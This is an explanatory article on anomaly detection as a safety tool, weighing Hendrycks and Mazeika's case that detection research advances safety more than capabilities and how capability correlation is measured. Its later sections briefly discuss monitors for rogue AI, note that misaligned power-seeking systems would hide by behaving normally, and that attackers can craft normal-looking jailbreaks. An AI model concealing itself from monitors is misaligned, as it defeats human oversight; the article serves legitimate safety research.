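# Robust anomaly detection as a way to advance AI safety faster than AI capabilities

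## Anomaly detection and differential progress: the basic ideas

Anomaly detection is the task of recognising inputs or behaviour that differ from what a system normally handles. In machine learning, a detector usually runs alongside a trained model and checks whether the current input is strange enough that a person or a cautious default rule should take over. Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but anomaly detection for modern neural networks is recent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the term "out-of-distribution detection" back only to 2017.

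Some AI safety researchers argue that robust anomaly detection deserves support as a research target in its own right, because it makes AI systems safer without making them more capable. Their argument applies differential progress, an idea from technology governance about the order in which technologies arrive.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and statisticians call the source of those examples a "distribution". An in-distribution input is of the same kind as the training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or belongs to a class absent from the training data. Many writers use "anomaly" to mean an OOD input, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where an anomaly can also be a rare but genuine case from the training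 source.

A classifier that tells cats from dogs has no right answer for a photograph of an aeroplane, because "cat" and "dog" are its only labels. Researchers call it semantic shift when an input belongs to a new class. A photograph of a cat taken at night causes a different problem if all the training pictures were taken in daytime. The right answer, "cat", is still available, and a good model should find it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the move from day to night as an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.)

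It also matters whether an input falls outside the conditions a system was designed for or is just rare in its training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. The car's makers didn't plan for Chinese signs. They did plan for rare European signs, but if only a few training images showed such a sign, the model may handle it no better than a Chinese one.

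For language, *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe, which is roughly a new class of document. Subtler changes can also cause failures. The paper cites a known case in which a summariser trained on BBC articles receives CNN articles and returns "All images are copyrighted" as its summary. Both sources are news, so this is closer to covariate shift, which in text can mean unfamiliar vocabulary, style and structure (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025).

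These definitions are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, whose training data cover so much of the web that, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between in-distribution and OOD has become blurry. One solution is to train a model on data narrow enough to make the boundary clear. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this by training a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typos, and then putting typos into a chosen share of the words. Another solution is to let the user define the boundary. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, an image counts as OOD if it fits none of the classes the user has listed. If the user listed cats and dogs,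 an aeroplane is an anomaly, even though CLIP's training data may well have included thousands of aeroplanes. So for broadly trained models, a person has to specify what counts as normal, and a detector can be no better than that specification.

### Score, threshold and fallback

A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The system's response to a flag is called the fallback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest telling the user that no output is possible. In the driving example of Yang and colleagues, the car issues a warning and hands control to the driver. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for the field, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) have the detector trigger a fail-safe policy and also refer the case to a human. A flag changes nothing without a fallback, and a poor fallback, such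 as handing control to a sleeping driver, can be worse than carrying on. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to decide before deployment how a system will respond to alerts.

The best-known score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a simple baseline for later methods to improve on in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all of them. The score is the largest of these probabilities.

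Suppose the cat–dog classifier receives an ordinary photograph of a cat and produces logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 57.3, or 0.95. For the aeroplane, it produces logits of 2 and 1.5. The exponentials are 7.4 and 4.5, so the larger probability is 7.4 / 11.9, or 0.62. The larger probability tends to be high for normal inputs, so subtracting it from 1 gives an anomaly score that tends to be higher for strange inputs. The cat scores 0.05 and the aeroplane 0.38. With a threshold of 0.2, the system labels the cat and flags the aeroplane.

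These invented logits make the anomaly easy to detect. Li and colleagues point out that an aeroplane may happen to have the features the classifier uses to separate cats from dogs, in which case it could also produce logits of 4 and 1 and go undetected. Training gave the model no reason to learn how aeroplanes differ from pets. Even so, they report that the maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive with newer scores.

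Part of its appeal is that it is a post-hoc detector, which engineers can add to a finished model without retraining it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 such methods in *One Model, Many Behaviors* and noted that they preserve the model's accuracy on normal inputs and need no examples of anomalies in advance. Some use the output probabilities, as above. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of the input, a long list of numbers called an embedding, lies from the embeddings of the training data.

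Distance scores are useful for models that write text, because these models don't choose from a short list of classes over which uncertainty could be measured. A common method averages the embeddings of all the tokens (words or word fragments) in a passage and measures how far that average lies from the usual one. Hofmann and colleagues show how this can fail with a toy example in which every normal passage has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every anomalous passage has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both pairs average to roughly (0, 0), so the detector cannot tell the passages apart, even though none of the anomalous tokens lies near the normal ones. Their own method learns which tokens to weight.

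A common way to set the threshold is to take normal examples that were not used in training and choose the value at which 95% of them pass. This requires no anomalies, which helps because the ones that matter are often ones nobody has collected. It also means that the detector will flag about one in twenty normal inputs.

### How researchers measure a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when anomalies are rare, because a detector that never flags anything is right almost every time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

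Suppose four normal inputs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and four anomalies score 0.08, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.45. There are 16 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input. The anomaly at 0.08 outranks two of the normal inputs, the one at 0.25 outranks three, and the other two outrank all four. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 81%.

An operator has to pick one threshold, though, and may want to know how many false alarms to expect when catching nearly every anomaly. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. With only four anomalies, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must drop to 0.08. The detector then also flags two of the four normal inputs, those at 0.10 and 0.30, so its FPR95 is 50% even though its AUROC looked respectable.

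FPR95 has two opposite definitions in the literature. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the one just given. Hofmann and colleagues instead set the threshold so that 95% of *normal* inputs pass, and their FPR95 is the share of anomalies that also pass. On one news-summarising task, that share was 4.67% with their method and 27.84% with the best earlier method, while the AUROC rose from 91.6% to 98.9%. Lower is better under both definitions, but figures based on one are not comparable with figures based on the other.

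Neither measure reflects how common anomalies are when the detector is in use. Suppose one input in a thousand is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 anomalies and 49,950 ordinary inputs, so only about one flag in 54 marks a real anomaly. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention to alarms because most are false.

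### Problems that resemble anomaly detection

The night-time cat shows why detection differs from generalisation, the ability to give correct answers on new inputs. For most tasks, a model that labels the cat correctly is better than one that flags it. Yang and colleagues reconcile the two aims by defining the detector's targets as inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" cover cases such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may prefer the model to refuse any scan that differs from the training data, even one it would probably have read correctly.

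A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. In an example from Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, it rains on 70% of the occasions when a calibrated forecaster says "70% chance of rain". If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, a well-calibrated classifier would give each a probability near 50%. The photograph may still be in-distribution, but a detector based on the maximum softmax probability would flag it. Li and colleagues consider it a basic flaw that such detectors confuse uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether any label applies.

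A network's confidence can also be badly calibrated and still rank normal inputs above anomalies. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. But real digits generally received even higher probabilities, and the AUROC was 90%.

Many companies guard chatbots with classifiers trained on known kinds of misuse, such as hate speech or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). These classifiers are not anomaly detectors, since they learn what harm looks like, and they can miss an attack unlike any in their training set. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents an anomaly detector fitted to about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. It flags whatever departs from those prompts, which can include unusual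 but harmless requests. On a benchmark of offensive language, it raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the harmful ones, compared with a false alarm rate of 75.2% for the best rival system. The comparison probably overstates the detector's advantage, because the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets and some of its success may come from recognising a text's source.

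Adversarial inputs are designed to make a model fail. The classic example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause the model to mislabel it. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the detection of these inputs to a separate paper. Yang and colleagues count them as covariate shift, because the correct label has not changed. Ganguly and colleagues hold that jailbreaks are OOD by definition, since they must depart from natural language to work. That claim seems too strong, because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for harmful prompts that read like ordinary ones. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues expected malicious users to use machine learning for this purpose.

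The word "robust" covers both worries, which are easy to confuse. A detector may be robust to new kinds of anomaly, so that one tuned on aeroplanes also flags X-rays and random noise. In 2021, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues reported that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise. A detector may also be robust to an adversary who searches for inputs that it will pass. Because an adversary deliberately looks for blind spots, good results on new kinds of anomaly are only weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attack.

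### Differential progress

The other half of the argument is differential technological development, a policy the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats to humanity's survival. The policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order.

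Bostrom's examples came from outside AI. He argued that defences against self-replicating nanomachines should be in place before many powers can build the machines, and that vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics should come before the means to make biological weapons. He treated developments that help attack and defence equally as broadly neutral for security, so a development has to help defence more than attack to improve security.

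In that paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help with the other dangers, though he granted that it carried dangers of its own. Later writers applied the principle to AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in LessWrong's *differential intellectual progress* entry, widened it from technology to knowledge in general, including philosophy. They wrote that for AI, this means progress on safety should "outpace our progress on the problems of AI capability", so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary superhuman ones.

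Differential progress can also mean favoring some AI capabilities over others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes encouraging capabilities such as AI for forecasting or policy advice, and restricting others, such as AI that automates AI research. Interest in the idea extends beyond people who worry about superintelligence. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, present it as a consideration for research funders and regulators, and name synthetic biology and AI as promising places to apply it. It depends on predicting which technologies will reduce risk and having some influence over their timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

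Anomaly detection appears to fit the safety side of Muehlhauser and Salamon's division, because a post-hoc detector doesn't change the model's ordinary answers and only adds a way to stop when it flags an anomaly. Whether research on detectors shifts the balance between safety and capabilities is a separate question. The argument that it does has five premises, and testing it requires a way to measure safety and capability separately.

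## The argument that anomaly detection helps safety more than capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is a guide for researchers who want to know whether their work lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. It covers general safety engineering, ways of influencing AI systems that don't exist yet, and the relation between safety and capabilities, and it uses anomaly detection as an example in each part. Hendrycks and Mazeika had a stake in the subject because they had both helped write *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which found that training a detector on varied anomalies helps it recognise kinds it wasn't trained on.

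### How a detector lowers risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika break the risk from any source of danger into three factors:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common the danger is, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, and the equation isn't meant for calculation.

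They then sort safety research by the factor it reduces. Alignment research tries to give AI systems acceptable goals, so it reduces the hazard. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual events, so it reduces vulnerability. Monitoring, which includes anomaly detection, reduces exposure. The 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, explained an earlier version of the equation with a wet floor, where monitoring corresponds to a warning sign. The sign doesn't dry the floor, but people who heed it walk somewhere else. Similarly, a detector doesn't change the model, but people rely on the model less often in situations it can't handle well.

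One way to measure the benefit is to count "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect detectors to add nines by catching a system's unusual behaviour before it becomes more dangerous. Suppose a system fails dangerously in one task out of 1,000, which is three nines. If a detector catches 90% of those failures in time and the fallback always works, one task in 10,000 will still fail dangerously, which is four nines. A detector that catches only half of them adds 0.3 of a nine. Hendrycks and Mazeika care about every nine because humanity cannot recover from even one existential catastrophe. If such catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, an assumption they admit is simplistic, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

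A detector also adds a layer to defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. When it detects an unfamiliar situation, it can trigger a fail-safe. How much protection it adds depends on whether it fails on different inputs from the other layers. A post-hoc detector that reads the model's own features can fail on the same inputs as the model. For example, if an aeroplane produces the features of a cat in the model, the detector may not flag it as an anomaly.

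Some of the benefits are indirect. Better detectors reduce alarm fatigue, and they can automate some of the reporting of problems and make inspections cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that these effects count because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, so research can reduce risk without fixing any particular failure.

The dangers they hope to detect include systems that achieve a high score without doing what their designers wanted, people who use AI for weapons research, and abilities that emerge unexpectedly in a model. They are more tentative about AI deception, which detectors "could possibly" help catch in the future. The paper's most ambitious examples, which go far beyond a score that separates cats from aeroplanes, are an "AI watchdog" that would warn of rogue AI systems well in advance and detectors that would continually scan hospitals for new biological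 threats.

### The case for starting early

Hendrycks and Mazeika think this research is worth doing before the most dangerous systems exist. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They also point to the internet, which remains less secure because its early protocols had little built-in security. Researchers began working on anomaly detection for deep learning several years before the paper, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think the methods are more mature because of that early start.

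They suggest that by the time a crisis comes, research might have made detection methods simple and reliable enough for regulators to require them. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly argued in 2021 that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers have ready-made solutions to offer.

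This is a hope about future methods, and a rule requiring a simple method would not necessarily be simple. A regulator would still have to specify which anomalies a detector must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. The choice of anomalies matters because a detector that does well on one set of test anomalies can do badly on another.

### How capabilities entered the argument

The points so far show only that detectors are useful, and the case made in 2021 went little further. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended anomaly detection only for its safety value. They thought organisations running powerful AI might become like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where operators depend on early warnings. They also argued that malicious users have a reason to try new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to identify and prevent. They didn't discuss whether the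 research might make AI more capable, but they did focus on problems that greater capabilities would make worse or that looked likely to become harder during the decade.

The claim about capabilities came in 2022, in the paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika and in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of forum posts that made "minimal capabilities externalities" one of its three pillars. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. So if a method improves a safety score by making the model more intelligent in general, its effect on overall risk is unclear.

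One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset before any specific task. Pretraining makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A company could pretrain a better model and present its higher detection score as safety research, even though the company would have built the model anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default, preferably without affecting general capabilities.

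The fifth post in the sequence, which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies this standard to a list of research areas. It assesses how much general progress in AI would help with each problem, and how much progress on the problem would help AI in general. It says general progress helps anomaly detection "somewhat". It describes side effects on capabilities as especially easy to avoid, mainly because most detection research works with fixed models. It also proposes using detectors in AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, to block any action that has no precedent.

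### What the ImageNet plot shows

The main evidence is a scatter plot of models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It compares each model's accuracy at labelling the photographs with its AUROC at detecting anomalies. Among ordinary models, the two rise together. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat this trend as the default, and they call a method a "capabilities method" if it improves detection only as much as the gain in accuracy predicts. But the plot also shows that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy, which puts a model above the trend.

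Suppose AUROC rises by half a point for every point of accuracy, and a model has 70% accuracy and 73% AUROC. One team raises accuracy to 80% and AUROC to 78%, as the trend predicts. Another team also raises AUROC to 78% but leaves accuracy at 70%. Both teams gain five points on a safety score, but only the team that left accuracy unchanged has made differential progress.

The plot is good evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how well a model detects anomalies. It also suggests that even perfect accuracy would leave detection imperfect, because the trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88% at 100% accuracy. This second conclusion is less certain because it extends the line beyond the models used to fit it, and the trend may not stay linear.

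The correlation doesn't explain why more accurate models detect anomalies better, either. They may also have more training data or a better architecture, so a new way of raising accuracy could leave detection better or worse than the trend predicts. The fifth post gives the example of mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. This technique is common in capabilities research but makes anomaly detection worse.

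The plot is much weaker evidence about whether detection research as a whole leaves capabilities alone. ImageNet accuracy is only a stand-in for general capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define to include reasoning and making sequences of decisions. A method could leave accuracy unchanged and still make training cheaper, or give other researchers an idea for building a more capable model, and neither effect would show up on the plot. The AUROC is a stand-in too, because it depends on which anomalies researchers chose for the test, and a rogue AI system would be a very different target.

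### Detectors as a substitute for other safety research

Anomaly detection would matter even more if it could replace other kinds of safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that robust anomaly detectors and other monitoring tools could handle many of the same problems as scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge, such as code that might contain subtle sabotage.

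This claim comes from a list of arguments for and against scalable oversight that Ren and colleagues label "dubious", not from the paper's findings. They include such lists to show that verbal arguments are an unreliable guide to research, and they prefer to measure how closely safety scores track capabilities. They made no such measurement for anomaly detection, which they grouped with areas that lacked well-established benchmarks.

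The suggestion also looks incomplete. Scalable oversight aims to give developers feedback they can train a model on, such as a judgment that one answer is better than another. An anomaly detector can flag an answer as unusual, but an unusual answer may be the better one.

### Five premises

The argument below is the writer's reconstruction, based on claims that Hendrycks and his co-authors make in different places. They never set out the whole argument step by step.

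1. Ordinary progress in AI capabilities will not supply good detectors.
2. Research on detection adds little to general capabilities.
3. Researchers can make detectors robust, both to new kinds of anomaly and to adversaries.
4. What detectors flag includes what is dangerous.
5. Earlier deployment and harmful uses of detectors do not cancel the benefit.

If all five hold, research on robust anomaly detection makes AI safer by more than any accompanying gain in capabilities would have. The argument depends on every one of them. For example, if more capable models became good detectors by themselves, dedicated research would only produce good detectors sooner. If detectors worked well but dangerous behaviour looked normal, the research would raise benchmark scores but do little for safety.

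The proponents argue mostly for the two premises about capabilities. They rely on the trend among ImageNet models to show that ordinary progress will not supply good detectors. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote concludes that even perfect accuracy would not come close to solving anomaly detection, with or without an adversary. To the objection that more intelligent models will detect anomalies easily, it replies that it is hard to argue that even a superintelligence would notice every rare event and every new form of attack as soon as it began, leaving no room for an earlier warning. But the objection doesn't require perfect detection, because more capable models could miss some anomalies and still catch most of those that dedicated research would have taught them to catch.

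Hendrycks and Mazeika also use a risk questionnaire for the outlier exposure paper to defend the premise that detection research adds little to capabilities. They say the work could speed up capabilities progress through active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it will learn from. A better measure of how unfamiliar an example is to the model might improve that choice. They consider the risk small because anomaly detection and active learning had shared little until then and because uncertainty-based active learning was not very powerful. It helps that they raised the problem themselves, though they were assessing their own paper.

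There is less evidence on robustness. Outlier exposure provides evidence about detecting new kinds of anomaly, but not about withstanding adversaries. The fifth post acknowledges that researchers were "only slightly focused" on adversarial anomaly detection. It also calls detecting image anomalies one of the hardest problems in image understanding and says progress has been even slower than in adversarial robustness, though it adds that this may be because the field is smaller. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave anomaly detection the highest of three tractability ratings, meaning that a large research effort would be very fruitful. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it the middle rating. Both papers call their ratings rough, so the change may not mean much, but nobody had yet shown that robust detectors were within reach.

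The proponents mostly assume that detectors will flag what is dangerous. Their best argument for this is that people who misuse AI have a reason to try something new if familiar methods stop working. Even then, a new strategy may not look new to the detector. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that classifiers trained on known dangers are sometimes more useful for monitoring, and they reserve anomaly detection for dangers that nobody has anticipated. They also say that detection may be essential for finding misaligned or power-seeking AI systems because these would probably hide. But a system that hides well will try to behave normally, which makes it harder to flag. Another problem, listed among the criticisms in the fifth post, is that detecting a rogue model will not help anyone stop it if it is already virtually unstoppable.

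Hendrycks and Mazeika raise the main objections to the last premise but answer them briefly. Some critics argue that safety research creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies lacked credible safety efforts at the time, and that the field should guard against false security in the future. They also acknowledge that totalitarian governments could use anomaly detectors to entrench their power. They believe the "myriad benefits" outweigh this risk, but don't estimate the size of either.

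## How to tell a gain in safety from a gain in capability

The first two premises are about how detection and general capabilities affect each other. To test either one, researchers need to separate gains in detection from those that a more capable model would have brought anyway. The 2022 ImageNet plot shows this separation visually, as models above a trend line. Researchers can also define it exactly, but the results depend on how they measure capability and which models they compare.

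### Distance from the trend

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) developed the exact form for a related problem, where a classifier must label unfamiliar pictures correctly instead of flagging them. The paper explains the difficulty with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the unfamiliar pictures, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point ahead on the unfamiliar pictures, but it drops 14 points between the tests, while the first drops only five. Someone who compared only the scores on unfamiliar pictures would wrongly conclude that the second model is more robust, when it is just a better classifier overall.

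Their solution was to fit a trend to ordinary models and measure how far a new model lies above it. For anomaly detection, the steps are:

1. Take ordinary models, trained without any special effort to improve detection. Record each one's accuracy and its AUROC, using the same detector and the same anomalies throughout.
2. Fit a trend that predicts AUROC from accuracy.
3. Measure the accuracy and AUROC of a model that uses the new method. The differential gain is its AUROC minus the AUROC that the trend predicts at its accuracy.

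The second step has to exclude models that use the new method, because they would shift the trend towards their own results and make the gain look smaller.

Suppose the trend is AUROC = 60 + 0.3 × accuracy, with both in percent. An ordinary model with 76% accuracy then has an AUROC of 82.8%. Four teams try to improve that model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the trend | Differential gain |
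|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 88.0 | 82.8 | +5.2 |
| B | 86 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 0 |
| C | 86 | 91.0 | 85.8 | +5.2 |
| D | 50 | 78.0 | 75.0 | +3.0 |

Method B raises the AUROC by three points, but any ordinary model with 86% accuracy would have reached the same AUROC. Methods A and C have the same differential gain, but C also makes the model ten points more accurate, which is a large capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to report a method's effect on capabilities alongside its effect on safety, using capability proxies such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games.

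Method D lies above the trend but makes the model 4.8 points worse at detection. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, which compares a model's scores before and after the method is applied. A useful method has to do well on both measures. They found real cases like D among classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. On a test that used the worst of several nearly identical video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but those built on ResNet-50, a widely used network design, averaged 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50.

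The trend isn't always a straight line. Taori and colleagues got a good fit on several tests by first converting accuracies to log-odds, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that some changes in the data produce no linear trend. Fitting a straight line to a curved pattern would make some ordinary models appear to have gains they don't have.

The choice of capability measure can even reverse the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, on a newer set of ImageNet-style pictures. With ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability, the YFCC models mostly scored above the ImageNet models' trend, but with accuracy on YFCC photographs as the measure, the ImageNet models came out ahead. A model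 tends to do worse on a test that doesn't match its training data, so predicting its accuracy on the new pictures from that test gives too low a figure. Predicting from both accuracies at once removes much of this effect. In a similar comparison with models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, using both cut the ImageNet models' average advantage on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

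### A capabilities score for language models

Language models do so many things that no single test measures their general capability the way ImageNet accuracy does for image classifiers. Ren and colleagues therefore built a composite score in *Safetywashing*, a paper named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has four steps.

1. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They put the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
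2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the matrix's first principal component, which is the set of benchmark weights that spreads the models out as much as possible. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
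4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, the correlation is 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%.

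The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so this one score captures much of how they differ, though far from all of it. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that introduced the paper, a reader asked why the team hadn't averaged the benchmarks instead. A co-author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, and expected an average to give very similar results. The score also correlates strongly with the amount of computation used in training, at 96.5% among 27 base models, which have had no chat training.

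Ren and colleagues call a safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities low if it is below 40%. Their capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 40% cutoff is a convention, and a benchmark at 38% hardly differs from one at 42%. Around half of the safety benchmarks they tested had high correlations. The language models were all open and available by mid-2024, so the figures describe systems much weaker than the best of 2026.

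### Two measures of one property

Some of the largest differences were between benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing.

| Property | Measure | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score | Language | 95.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Language | 20.1% |
| Adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A | Vision | 97.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Gradient-based attacks | Vision | −41.8% |

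For calibration, "capability" here means accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the vision models, it means accuracy on ImageNet.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Lower is better for both. To see why they disagree, take all the questions that a model answers with confidence c, and let p be the share it gets right. The squared error is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong, so the average is

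p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero if confidence matches the success rate. The second, the refinement term, doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. It shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a more accurate model usually gets a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved. The RMS calibration error leaves this term out. It is the square root of the average of (p − c)² over all levels of confidence.

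Two hypothetical models show the conflict. The first always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The second always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its RMS calibration error is 0.09 because it is overconfident, and its Brier score is 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The second model therefore has the better (lower) Brier score despite its worse calibration. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

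The AUROC has a similar weakness. The overall figure averages the detector's AUROC on anomalies against normal inputs the model labels correctly and its AUROC against those the model mislabels, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a detector scores 92% against correctly labelled inputs and 60% against mislabelled ones, which are often harder to tell from anomalies. If the model's accuracy rises from 76% to 86% and those two scores stay the same, the overall AUROC rises from 84.3% (0.76 × 92 + 0.24 × 60) to 87.5%, although the detector is no better at separating anomalies from either group. Krumpl and colleagues report the two scores separately, so readers can see when a gain comes only from higher accuracy.

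The two robustness benchmarks also differ in whether they adapt to the model being tested. ImageNet-A is a fixed collection of natural photographs that an earlier classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong. A gradient-based attack uses the target model's internal calculations to build adversarial images for that model. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks may be easier to use for safetywashing than attacks that adapt. If the same holds for anomaly detectors, a detector's score on a fixed set of anomalies could rise with capability even if the detector became no better at resisting an adversary.

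Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, though. Ren and colleagues tested ImageNet-A on standard models and the gradient-based attacks almost entirely on models trained to resist attack. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that ordinary models usually have little or no resistance to such attacks. Their resistance would therefore vary too little to show much correlation with capability. Training against attacks tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so the −41.8% may reflect how heavily each model was trained to resist attacks more than how capable it would otherwise have been.

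### Anomaly detection and the fixed model

Ren and colleagues skipped anomaly detection because it lacked established benchmarks. That reason is slightly odd for images, since they cite OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image detectors, in the same discussion.

A much larger audit also leaves out anomaly detection. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety. They sorted these into seven concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal. The concept nearest to anomaly detection, "safety detection", is about recognising unsafe content. In the closest later study, Krumpl and colleagues compared AUROC with ImageNet accuracy across 56 image classifiers. They found an overall correlation near zero, although AUROC rose with accuracy at first and then fell slightly.

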